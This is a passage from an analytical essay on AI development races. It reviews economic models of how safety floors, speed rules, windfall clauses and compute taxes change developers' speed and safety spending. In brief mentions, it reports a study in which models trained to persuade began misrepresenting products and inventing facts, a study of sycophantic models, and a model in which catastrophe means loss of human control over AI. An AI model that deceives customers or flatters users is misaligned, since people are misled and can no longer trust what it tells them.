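Even a compounding lead might not stay exclusive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks rivals could use what it knows. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that outperforms human researchers, and perhaps the model itself.

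### Does strategic power need a lasting lead?

A lag of 6–7 months matters more in cybersecurity than in office software. A state might do lasting damage with a few months of superiority in cyberattacks, whereas a company has to keep its customers for years to profit from them.

The same lag limits how long a state could keep such an ability to itself. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

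If a lead in AI compounds, arriving first would bring a much larger strategic advantage, because rivals might have no time to copy the leader or build defenses. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Whoever had such a system even a few months before anyone else might gain far more than sales, but no past lead in AI shows how much more.

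### The prize developers believe in

Developers choose their speed before they know what winning will bring, so their choice depends on the prize they expect. In the lottery contest described earlier, two developers competing for a prize of 100 each go at a speed of 25. If both wrongly believe that the prize is 200, each goes at 50, and together they spend the entire real prize on racing. If only one makes this mistake and the other knows about it, their combined speed still rises from 50 to 66.7. A floor could therefore fail to slow the race even if the true first-mover advantage were small.

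Some industry leaders seem to expect a very large prize. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the Gemini team in a memo that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and called for 60-hour weeks, according to the newsletter Turing Post. The Next Web reported that a DeepMind executive has presented self-improving AI as the return on spending on data centers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to invest up to $205 billion in 2026.

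Spending on that scale is only weak evidence that companies expect the winner to take everything, because a company might also invest $205 billion for a share of a market with room for several. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for running AI models seemed to be growing much faster than supply, which would justify a lot of building even without a race.

Beliefs about who is ahead can also be badly wrong. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described Google as pulling ahead of its rivals. In August, SemiAnalysis put Google's chance of reaching the top again at zero. FutureSearch expected Gemini 4 in June 2027 and thought a release before March 2027 was unlikely. Google released it on October 13, 2026. Developers know more about their own work than outsiders do, but they also have to guess what their rivals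 are keeping private. A developer that fears a compounding lead has a reason to hurry before the evidence arrives, because by then it might be too late to catch up.

Better evidence could change these beliefs, and METR-style assessments at several developers would help most. If each developer got a similar speed-up within a few months of the others, and the pace then leveled off, fears of a runaway lead would be hard to justify. Evaluators could also measure followers' lag on private tests, counting from the end of training instead of the release date. If the lag stayed short while progress accelerated, that would show followers were getting the speed-up too.

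Profits would be the most useful measure of the commercial prize. If the second and third developers to offer an ability earned nearly as much from it as the first, the prize would be divisible, and a developer would lose little by arriving a few months late. The same would be true if customers routinely split their work among several developers. Strategic power is harder to test in advance, but governments could at least check whether defenders can fix the weaknesses a new model finds before rivals have a model that can exploit them.

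## Do developers keep a safety margin above a binding floor?

Developers can do more than a safety floor requires. This margin matters because regulators know less about AI systems than the companies that build them, and will sometimes set the floor too low. But a developer that expects a large prize for coming first has a reason to do only what the floor requires. It might do more if it were far enough ahead to accept the delay, if losing the race mattered less to it, or if its customers paid for safety.

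### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can get ahead only by skimping on safety. Each of *n* developers has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful system, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety doesn't matter, because their systems come too late.

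Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward its rivals. A developer with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the system is safe, winning is worth *e* more than losing, so enmity takes the place of the prize in this model.

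Suppose that nobody knows any developer's capability, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because organizations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. If a developer cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut gains it 0.01 × *se*/*μ*. But the developer had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by 0.01, so the expected cost is 0.01/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

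*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, developers choose full safety. With five developers, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable developer wins, but its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second. To overtake, the second developer must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second developer gets almost *s* − Δ by overtaking and (1 − *e*)*s* by letting the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or chooses full safety if its lead is large enough.

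With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is only 0.1. Averaged over all possible leads among five developers, the probability of disaster is 83%, compared with 80% when the developers have no information. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that uninformed developers are always the safest.

### Adding a floor to the race

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a safety floor, so this analysis extends their model. Suppose a law forbids any safety level below *f* and every developer obeys it.

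If nobody knows any capabilities and *f* is higher than *μ*/(*en*), every developer chooses exactly *f*. In the example with five developers, a floor of 0.6 raises everyone's safety from 0.2 to 0.6 and cuts the probability of disaster from 80% to 40%. Each developer still wins one race in five, so its expected payoff triples from 0.04 to 0.12. All five would vote for the floor, as the equalization argument predicts.

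But developers would still like to cut safety. At a safety level of 0.6, a developer that cut its level by 0.01 would gain 0.006 and lose 0.002. A developer exempt from the law would cut its safety to about 0.4 and double its chance of winning. The incentive to cut is stronger than it was without the floor, when the gain and loss were equal, because the floor makes the winner more likely to succeed and so makes winning worth more.

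With five developers and *e* = 1, no developer would exceed a floor of 0.6 unless *μ* were above 3. A *μ* above 3 means that the possible gap in capability between two developers is more than three times the head start one of them could get by giving up safety altogether.

The result is different if developers know each other's capabilities. Suppose again that *e* = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. Without a floor, the leader can't stay at a safety level of 0.7, because its rival would drop to just below 0.6 and win. The two would keep undercutting each other until the leader was at 0.1 and its rival at 0. With a floor of 0.6, the rival can't go below 0.6, so the leader can win with a safety level of 0.7. Going any lower would only endanger its own success. The floor therefore raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.7, which is more than the law requires.

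In general, the leader's safety is the larger of Δ/*e* and *f* + Δ, up to a maximum of 1. The equalization argument works well here. The leader skimped on safety because its rival could undercut it, and once the floor prevents that, the leader uses its whole lead for safety.

In an intermediate case, each developer knows only its own capability and exceeds the floor only if that capability is above *fe*(*n* − 1). With the same numbers, this threshold is 2.4, so no developer exceeds the floor, because capability is at most 1. The table gives the probability of disaster in all three cases, with five developers, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.

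| What developers know | No floor | Floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 80% | 40% |
| Only their own | 83% | 40% |
| Everyone's | 83% | 24% |

The floor reverses the finding about information. Uninformed developers stay at the floor because they can't tell whether they have room to exceed it, while an informed leader can tell. This holds for any floor high enough to bind the uninformed developers. A regulator that imposed such a floor might therefore want developers to disclose how capable their systems are, although requiring this without a floor would be a mistake.

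However, the margin is only as wide as the lead, and the top AI developers often overtake one another. A developer that might lose its place within weeks has little lead to use for safety, and if it isn't sure how far ahead it is, it may not risk using any. Capability is fixed in the model, so a leader can use its lead only for safety. In practice, it could also use the lead to get further ahead.

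### Would developers do more if losing mattered less?

Developers skimp less on safety when losing bothers them less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce enmity, such as building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. In their model, any reduction in enmity makes the race safer, but with a floor in place, a small reduction may have no effect. The table shows the winner's safety level with five developers and *μ* = 1.

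| Enmity | No information, no floor | No information, floor of 0.6 | Known lead of 0.1, no floor | Known lead of 0.1, floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If nobody knows any developer's capability, developers exceed the floor only if enmity is below 1/3. If everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.1, the leader takes more safety than the floor plus the extra its lead allows only if enmity is below 1/7.

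Developers could reduce enmity by sharing the winnings. Tan proposed a windfall clause as one remedy for the race to launch, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added one to the Armstrong model. In that version, developers pledge in advance that the winner will give a share *τ* of any extremely large profits to good causes. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no developer is bound alone.

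The donated money is worth the same to a developer whether it wins or loses, so only the rest is worth racing for. Let *d* measure how much developers dislike seeing the money go to charity, on the same scale as enmity, so that *d* = 0 means they like it as much as keeping the money and *d* = 1 means it is as bad as a disaster. The clause then reduces enmity from *e* to

*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*)

With *e* = 1, *d* = 0.4, no floor and no pledge, the leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1. If developers pledge half of the windfall, enmity falls to 0.625 and the leader's safety rises only to 0.16. If they pledge about 94%, the leader chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.625 even though it gives nearly all the money away, because without the pledge it would probably have caused a disaster.

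Bova and colleagues found that developers gain by agreeing to such a clause in a wide range of races. The clause is more attractive when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors or capability matters less. They also found that developers who signed early would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead.

These findings weaken if a floor has already made the race safer, though this is again an extension of the model. With a floor of 0.6, the leader in the example expects 0.7 without the clause, so it would refuse a pledge that left it with 0.625. A pledge of less than about 91% would not raise the leader's safety above 0.7.

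Developers would still agree to the clause if they had to decide before anyone knew who was ahead. With five developers and *μ* = 1, each would expect about 0.15 from the race with the floor alone, and 0.6 if all of them pledged the whole windfall. But whoever turned out to lead would regret agreeing, because the leader always expects more than 0.6 with the floor alone. Without the floor, the leader would want to withdraw only about 1% of the time.

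A windfall clause added to a floor would therefore have to be adopted early and be impossible to cancel. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement could be difficult, because a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### Do customers pay for safety?

Safety can attract customers in a market, whereas in the race model it only slows a developer down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because businesses value trust and reliability. If that is right, a developer could exceed the floor out of self-interest, no matter how intense the race is.

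Some experiments support Amodei. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. Their average bid was close to the guarantee's theoretical value, and people who used the personalized service were willing to pay more than that. But real safety certificates can seldom remove all doubt about a risk, as this label did.

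Customers don't necessarily want a less careful product either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether people prefer models that flatter and agree with them more. Participants rated a more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. The differences are small, but they suggest companies would gain nothing by making their current models more sycophantic.

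Competition for customers can also reward dishonesty when buyers can't check the claims made to them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more persuasive, but they also began to misrepresent products and invent facts. Real customers might have caught more of the deception than the simulated ones did.

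AI safety is harder to check than most product features. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that customers struggle to evaluate safety and may put features and performance first.

Even well-informed customers pay mainly for their own protection. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that a user can do as well with several models that each have the wrong goals as with one perfectly aligned model, provided that some mixture of the companies' goals comes close to the user's. But what is good for the user may be bad for other people, as when a model helps a customer carry out a cyberattack.

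The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many of the possible harms from AI fall on people other than the customers, as in the report's example of a system that creates intimate images of people without their consent. Customer demand could therefore support a margin above the floor in privacy and reliability, but it can't be expected to do the same for catastrophic risks.

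### How does a floor affect the most careful seller?

Suppose customers do value safety and can recognize it. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) analyzes what happens when a government sets a minimum quality standard for sellers that choose a quality, pay a fixed cost that rises with it, and then compete on price. Safety training is a similar cost, since a developer pays for it once and then sells the model to all its customers.

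In Ronnen's model, the highest-quality seller already exceeds the standard, but when the standard takes effect it improves its product further to stay distinct from its competition. It does this because the standard forces the lowest-quality seller to improve, which makes the products more alike and leads customers to give more weight to price. The highest-quality seller only partly restores the gap, so prices fall relative to quality and all consumers are better off.

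This is the most hopeful result for a margin above the floor, but it lowers the best seller's profits. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, explains that the best seller pays for more quality and still faces tougher competition. The worst seller's profits rise because customers pay for the higher quality, which it would not have chosen on its own. The equalization argument assumes that a floor helps the careful developer by removing its cost disadvantage. But if that developer attracts customers by being safer than its rivals, a floor also removes part of its advantage.

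The high-quality seller may also influence the rule. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell found in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* that if this seller can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and society is worse off. AI developers published voluntary safety policies before most governments had binding rules. But the result may not carry over, because a policy that a company can rewrite, as Anthropic did, is a weak commitment.

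The benefits of a standard also depend on how sellers compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) assumed that sellers choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Under that assumption, a mild standard reduces total welfare. Pezzino explains that both sellers lose profits, and that their losses exceed consumers' gains. Average quality still rises. If the standard is meant to prevent harm to outsiders, which these welfare totals leave out, the rise in quality may matter more than the lost profits.

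AI has features of both kinds of competition. Developers publish prices, but a shortage of chips can limit how much they sell.

With more than two sellers, it is uncertain whether a minimum standard raises or lowers the quality of the best one. Pezzino describes a 1998 model by Scarpa in which three sellers compete on price. The standard forces the lowest-quality seller to improve, and the middle seller improves too, to stay ahead of it. The stronger competition makes high quality less profitable, so the highest-quality seller lowers its quality.

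When Pezzino let three sellers compete on quantity instead, the standard barely changed the quality of the better two products. For each unit of quality it added to the worst product, the best gained about 0.012 units and the middle one lost about 0.010. Several companies compete at the frontier of AI, so these models give little reason to expect that a floor would make the safest of them much safer.

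### Who does the safety work in a supply chain?

Many people use AI through a company that has adapted a developer's model, such as a travel agency with a chatbot. The developer and the adapting company can both make the product safer, and each may leave the work to the other.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modeled one developer that sells access to several competing businesses. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, for example, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can do more safety training itself or pay the developer for a safer model. Tsoy found that competition generally makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents also takes sales from its rivals. The developer may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit its safety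 work creates for the businesses.

Suppose that in this model the market would lead each business to a total safety level of 100, in invented units. A floor of 80 on finished products changes nothing, and the businesses keep their margin of 20. If the floor is 120, they raise the total to exactly 120, which leaves no margin. The one exception is when a developer has so many customers that it profits from building an AI model safer than the floor requires. The businesses then add nothing.

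A safety floor that applies only to the developer may not make the finished product safer. Suppose the developer's work is worth 40 units of safety to each business and the businesses add 60, for a total of 100. If the law makes the developer raise its share to 70, the businesses add only 30 and the total is still 100. The developer's floor has to exceed 100 before the product becomes safer. Anyone who used the AI directly would benefit before the floor reached that level, but in Tsoy's model everyone uses it through a business.

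Tsoy considers ordinary errors and excludes catastrophic risks. This limit matters because the businesses invest in safety only to avoid costs that fall on them. A travel agency has little reason to pay for protection against a model that helps someone build a weapon, so the market may provide no such protection for a floor to displace.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a badly placed floor can even make products less safe. In their simplest model, a developer brings a system to some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it and can make it safer. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

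Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875. The table compares this outcome with the outcomes under three kinds of floor.

| Floor | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
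| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor of 0.49 for the specialist makes the product slightly less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level without the floor. The floor lets the developer stop working on safety. The specialist then does all the work needed to reach 0.49, because a payoff of 0.005 is still better than leaving the market. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces the product's safety in the same way, by about a quarter at worst.

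Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the revenue split in advance instead of fixing it at half. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and does some of the safety work, but the final safety level is again 0.49. They proved that some weak floor for the specialist backfires however the companies share the revenue, as long as each gets some of it.

Tsoy found no such backfiring, and says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues simplified the costs and left out competition among the specialists. The timing of the bargain may also matter. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on the split before either does any work, so the developer can neglect safety without losing its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, and a less safe AI model earns the developer less.

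The two models also differ on a floor for the developer alone, the case closest to the usual proposals for AI. In Laufer and colleagues' model, such a floor raises the final safety level in the table from 0.5 to 0.75, because the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does. In Tsoy's model, businesses do less when the developer does more. This is because Laufer and colleagues assume that each extra unit of safety brings in the same revenue, while Tsoy assumes that each extra unit prevents fewer accidents than the last. Tsoy's assumption seems more realistic for ordinary errors, so a regulator should not count on the developer's customers to add their own margin.

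The last row of the table is the best outcome for safety, and both companies also earn more than they would without regulation. A promise alone would not get them there, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75 and keep 0.313 than to go on to 1 and keep 0.25. That would leave the developer with 0.125, so it would not go to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues describe the pair of floors as a commitment device, because each company can rely on the other to do its share, and they suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. However, neither company keeps a margin above its floor, and either would do less if the law exempted it.

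## Does a shared safety requirement slow development or speed it up?

A safety floor can slow development or speed it up, depending mainly on where developers get the resources for the extra safety work. If they take computing power from customers, their research can continue at full speed, and the added safety may encourage them to go faster. If they have to take it from capability research, the floor slows them down. Gan's model and the model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn differ on this point.

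### How Gan's race works

Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate the programming behind AI research and ends when AI outperforms human experts at practically everything. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, a developer puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research, and 45% into serving customers. At that pace, the period lasts 18 months.

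Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress. A developer that halved the share of its computing power used for research, to 25%, would finish after 22.1 months. The delay is short partly because computing power keeps growing. Progress also accelerates, because stronger models do research faster. At full speed, a developer makes the second half of its progress in the last three months.

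The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened yet. A powerful AI system poses a danger for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one at any speed adds to the danger. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of this research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later capability level by about 64%.

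Delay lets safety researchers learn more before each stronger model arrives, but it also exposes everyone to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit outweighs the added exposure. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%.

The developers also compete for a prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it. A developer a year ahead of both its rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. The prize is worth three times what a developer keeps if it loses. A catastrophe at any of the three leaves all of them with nothing.

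### When is another month worth waiting for?

A common speed rule limits the pace of capability research for every developer. If it makes all three arrive a month later, nobody's chance of winning changes. The only cost is waiting a month longer for the money, which Gan puts at 0.25% of its value. Another month of delay is therefore worthwhile for the developers as a group if it cuts hazard by at least 0.25%. (A cut of that size raises the chance of getting through the period safely by about 0.25% of itself.)

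A developer that slows down alone also waits a month longer, and it falls behind the others. Its chance of winning drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which lowers its expected earnings by 2.5%. The delay itself brings the total loss to 2.75%. Slowing down alone makes only its own systems safer, and these account for a third of the total hazard. A developer would therefore accept the month alone only if a month's delay by all three cut hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

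Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this 8.3%. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that a month of delay removes. Competition for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5 points.

Racing developers settle on putting 50% of their computing power into research, where another month would cut hazard by exactly 8.3%. Under a common speed rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would put in only 0.06%. The takeoff period would last 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 6%. This rule requires no altruism, because the joint payoff excludes losses to people outside the three companies.

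### What happens when everyone must do more safety work?

Gan then raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 10% or 25% and lets each choose its research share again. The table gives the results, with the race lengths and the risks at an unchanged research share calculated from Gan's equations.

| Safety share | Research share chosen | Length of race (months) | Risk | Risk if research had stayed at 50% | Risk under a common speed rule |
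|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 18.0 | 75.0% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 17.1 | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 15.8 | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

The shared safety requirement speeds up the race. More safety research reduces the hazard that a month of delay can remove, so another month is no longer worth 8.3% at a research share of 50%. The developers speed up until another month is worth 8.3% again or they run out of computing power. With a 25% safety share, they run out of computing power first.

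The floor still lowers risk by 21 points, but the faster race offsets about a quarter of what the extra safety work would otherwise have achieved. Gan finds a similar pattern when safety research becomes more productive instead of more plentiful, with developers offsetting 26–34% of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly shows, in a model of two firms, that both can still end up racing at full speed even if safety progresses almost as fast as capabilities can.

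Gan assumes that half of what developers learn about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows only with the square root of the amount they use. A fivefold increase in the share of computing power devoted to safety, from 5% to 25%, therefore speeds up learning by only 62%. If safety research scaled better than this, a required minimum share would achieve more.

The comparison with 4.1% also makes the floor look weaker than it is, because the speed rule in that comparison lasts for years. If the speed rule could delay the end by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7% and the risk would be 47%, only moderately lower than the 53.6% risk with a 25% safety share and no speed rule.

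The speed rule and the floor work best together. Putting a research share of 7.7% and a safety share of 25% into Gan's equations gives a risk of about 16%. The speed rule gives safety researchers 30 months instead of 18, the floor makes each of those months more productive, and developers can't respond to the added safety by speeding up.

### What else could slow the race?

One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a common rule would bring. A milder cut to 10% by one developer leaves the risk at 68%, compared with 52% if all three made the same cut. OpenAI has argued in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab.

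A voluntary pledge by all three to slow down wouldn't hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan also concludes that the White House accord wouldn't slow the race, since it leaves developers free to choose their research shares.

Removing the contest has a much larger effect. If the prize went to a random developer regardless of arrival dates, each would put 0.33% of its computing power into research, the period would last 55 months, and the risk would be 12%. Weakening the contest also helps. If each month of lead counted for half as much, each developer would put 8% of its computing power into research, and the risk would be 49%.

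The share of the danger that the contest causes depends on what else has changed. Removing the contest first cuts the risk by 63 of the 69 points that a common speed rule would cut, or 91%. If each developer first had to count all of the hazard from its own research, and not just its third, the research share would fall to 3.1% and the risk to 33%. Removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the 69 points. The effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other, so neither has a fixed share. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65%.

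Publishing all capability research immediately would slow developers as much as the common speed rule. No developer could get ahead, because each finding would reach all of them at once. Each would also have a reason to weigh the whole hazard against the benefit, as the group would, because research by one developer would advance the shared technology by only a third as much as the same effort by each of the three, and would add a third as much hazard.

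Gan calls this an ideal form of open source and acknowledges that real releases fall short of it. Developers gain a head start when they delay publishing or keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign competitors. Developers might stop paying for research if they had to give all of it away, but in Gan's model they give up nothing they value by doing research.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

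The 75% risk is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18-month period from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation. The group said it was highly uncertain and gave the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan also reports a case in which the risk at full speed is 25%.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common speed rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
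| Cut in hazard a racing developer requires for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the excess risk, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

In the 25% case, developers still move much faster than they would under a common rule, but the rule prevents 21 points of risk instead of 69. The contest is no longer the main cause of risk on average.

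Gan infers the 8.3% rather than observing how much developers want to win. He assumes that they put half of their computing power into research and works out how much hazard another month would remove at that pace. Gan then attributes to the contest whatever impatience and shared hazard can't explain, which is less if the technology is less dangerous. The calculation implies that a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5 in the 75% case, but by only about 1.12 in the 25% case. Evidence about how much a lead is worth in AI could help show which is closer to the truth.

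The method fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. Impatience and shared hazard alone would then push developers beyond a 50% research share, so none of that share could be attributed to the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median risks of 5–10%, though they were not asked about a takeoff at full speed. The method also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

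The model leaves out revenue from customers, which is a more serious problem for the safety floor. With a 25% safety share, developers in the model put the other 75% of their computing power into research and serve no customers. A company with Anthropic's revenue would be unlikely to choose that. If developers had to give up sales to do more research, they would speed up less than they do in the model.

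The same omission removes their reason to skimp on safety. Computing power for customers is worth nothing to these developers, so if Gan let them choose their own safety share, they would move that computing power into safety. Gan's model can therefore show how developers would use the freedom a safety floor leaves them, but not how far they would cut safety without one.

### When safety resources come out of research

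Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues leave customers out of their model, so a firm divides its limited resources only between speed and safety. Requiring a firm to spend more on safety than it otherwise would therefore slows development. If a firm has 100 units and spends 95 of them on speed, a law requiring 25 for safety forces it to cut its spending on speed to 75. The firm may want to race as much as before, but it has fewer resources to do so.

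Their main finding is that spreading the same resources over more firms makes the industry spend more on speed and less on safety, and raises the danger from AGI. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI, as in Tan's model.

The number of firms also determines whether scarce resources make the race safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. This increases the risk when there are many firms, but can reduce it when there are few, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore slow a race between two or three developers but make it more dangerous.

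One firm's restraint also looks more promising here. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, whether rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. At the prize size Gan chose, they slow down only if the restraint is large.

The two models agree once the safety floor is high enough. At a 25% safety share, Gan's developers no longer devote anything to customers, so any further increase must come out of research. But research would by then have risen to 75%, so the floor would have to exceed 50% before it was certain to push research below its starting share.

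A real developer could take compute for safety from both customers and research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources for a single developer under regulation, not for developers in a race. If the regulator raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8% and the increase comes entirely from customers' share, every new capability still arrives on its original date, and the risk falls from 75% to 57.7%. If the increase comes from research instead and customers keep their 45%, a safety share of 14.3% reduces the risk to 54.8% but delays the end of the takeoff period by 1.2 months.

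Near full speed, each percentage point moved from research to safety postpones the end by 0.11 months, or about three days. A modest safety floor therefore slows development only slightly, even when all of it comes out of research.

The timing of the safety work makes more difference. In Gan's example, the safety share could start at 25.8% and drop back to 5% about a third of the way up the capability scale. Customers would lose no more than they would with a constant 14.8% share, but the risk would fall to 52.1% instead of 57.7%. This is because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less while the models are still weak. Gan has not tested this schedule in a race, where developers might respond to the early gain in safety by speeding up.

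It is uncertain whether developers would take the computing power for safety from research or from sales. Gan estimates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27–38% of its spending on computing power went to serving paying customers. An extra 20 percentage points for safety would take more than half of that share if it all came from sales. A developer with customers waiting for capacity might prefer to cut research, while one that expected an enormous prize for winning the race might prefer to cut sales.

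A rule can limit capability research by reserving computing power for customers as well as for safety. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers could be required to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. Without the minimum for customers, developers could meet the safety requirement by taking computing power from customers instead of from research.

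Even then, some of the safety work could speed up development. The same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and auditors may be unable to separate the two purposes. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of computing power reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% for research would. It proposes making developers publish what they do with the safety share, so that their competitors would also benefit from any gain in capability.

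### Does it help to make computing power more expensive?

A government could also slow the race by taxing computing power. A tax applies to safety research as well as capability research, so it could make AI either safer or more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when each would happen. Their developers buy computing power and use some of it (*P*) for performance and some (*S*) for safety. Leaving out constants, their main example is

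performance = √*P*

safety = √*S* / performance^*θ*

The number *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. If a developer uses four times as much computing power for both performance and safety, its system's performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double safety too, but the increase in performance divides safety by 2^*θ*. Safety therefore stays the same if *θ* is 1 and falls by half if *θ* is 2.

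A higher price has the opposite effects, because developers buy less computing power for both performance and safety. In this example, a higher price makes identical developers safer only if *θ* is greater than 1. More generally, it does so only if performance grows fast enough with computing power to outpace safety. Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving many cases on a computer, because the model is too complicated for a general proof.

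They also looked at subsidies for one developer. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the favored developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely if it goes to a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rival, because the rival may neglect safety to keep up.

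Jensen and colleagues did not model a safety floor, but their equations show that its effect would depend on what the law fixed. If the law required a fixed amount of safety spending, a developer could increase performance without spending more on safety. If it required a fixed level of safety, *S* would have to grow in proportion to *P*^*θ*. With *θ* equal to 1, a developer that doubled its computing power for performance would also have to double its computing power for safety. This safety cost would rise with speed, like the cost that slowed the lottery contest. But a safer outcome also makes winning more valuable, which encourages developers to go faster.

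### What do waiting periods and tests delay?

Some safety requirements take time instead of computing power. Their effect depends on which stage of development they hold up.

| Requirement | What it delays | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Test or waiting period before release | Sales | Research, training and use inside the company |
| Minimum age for models that do AI research | Automated research | Sales, training and human research |
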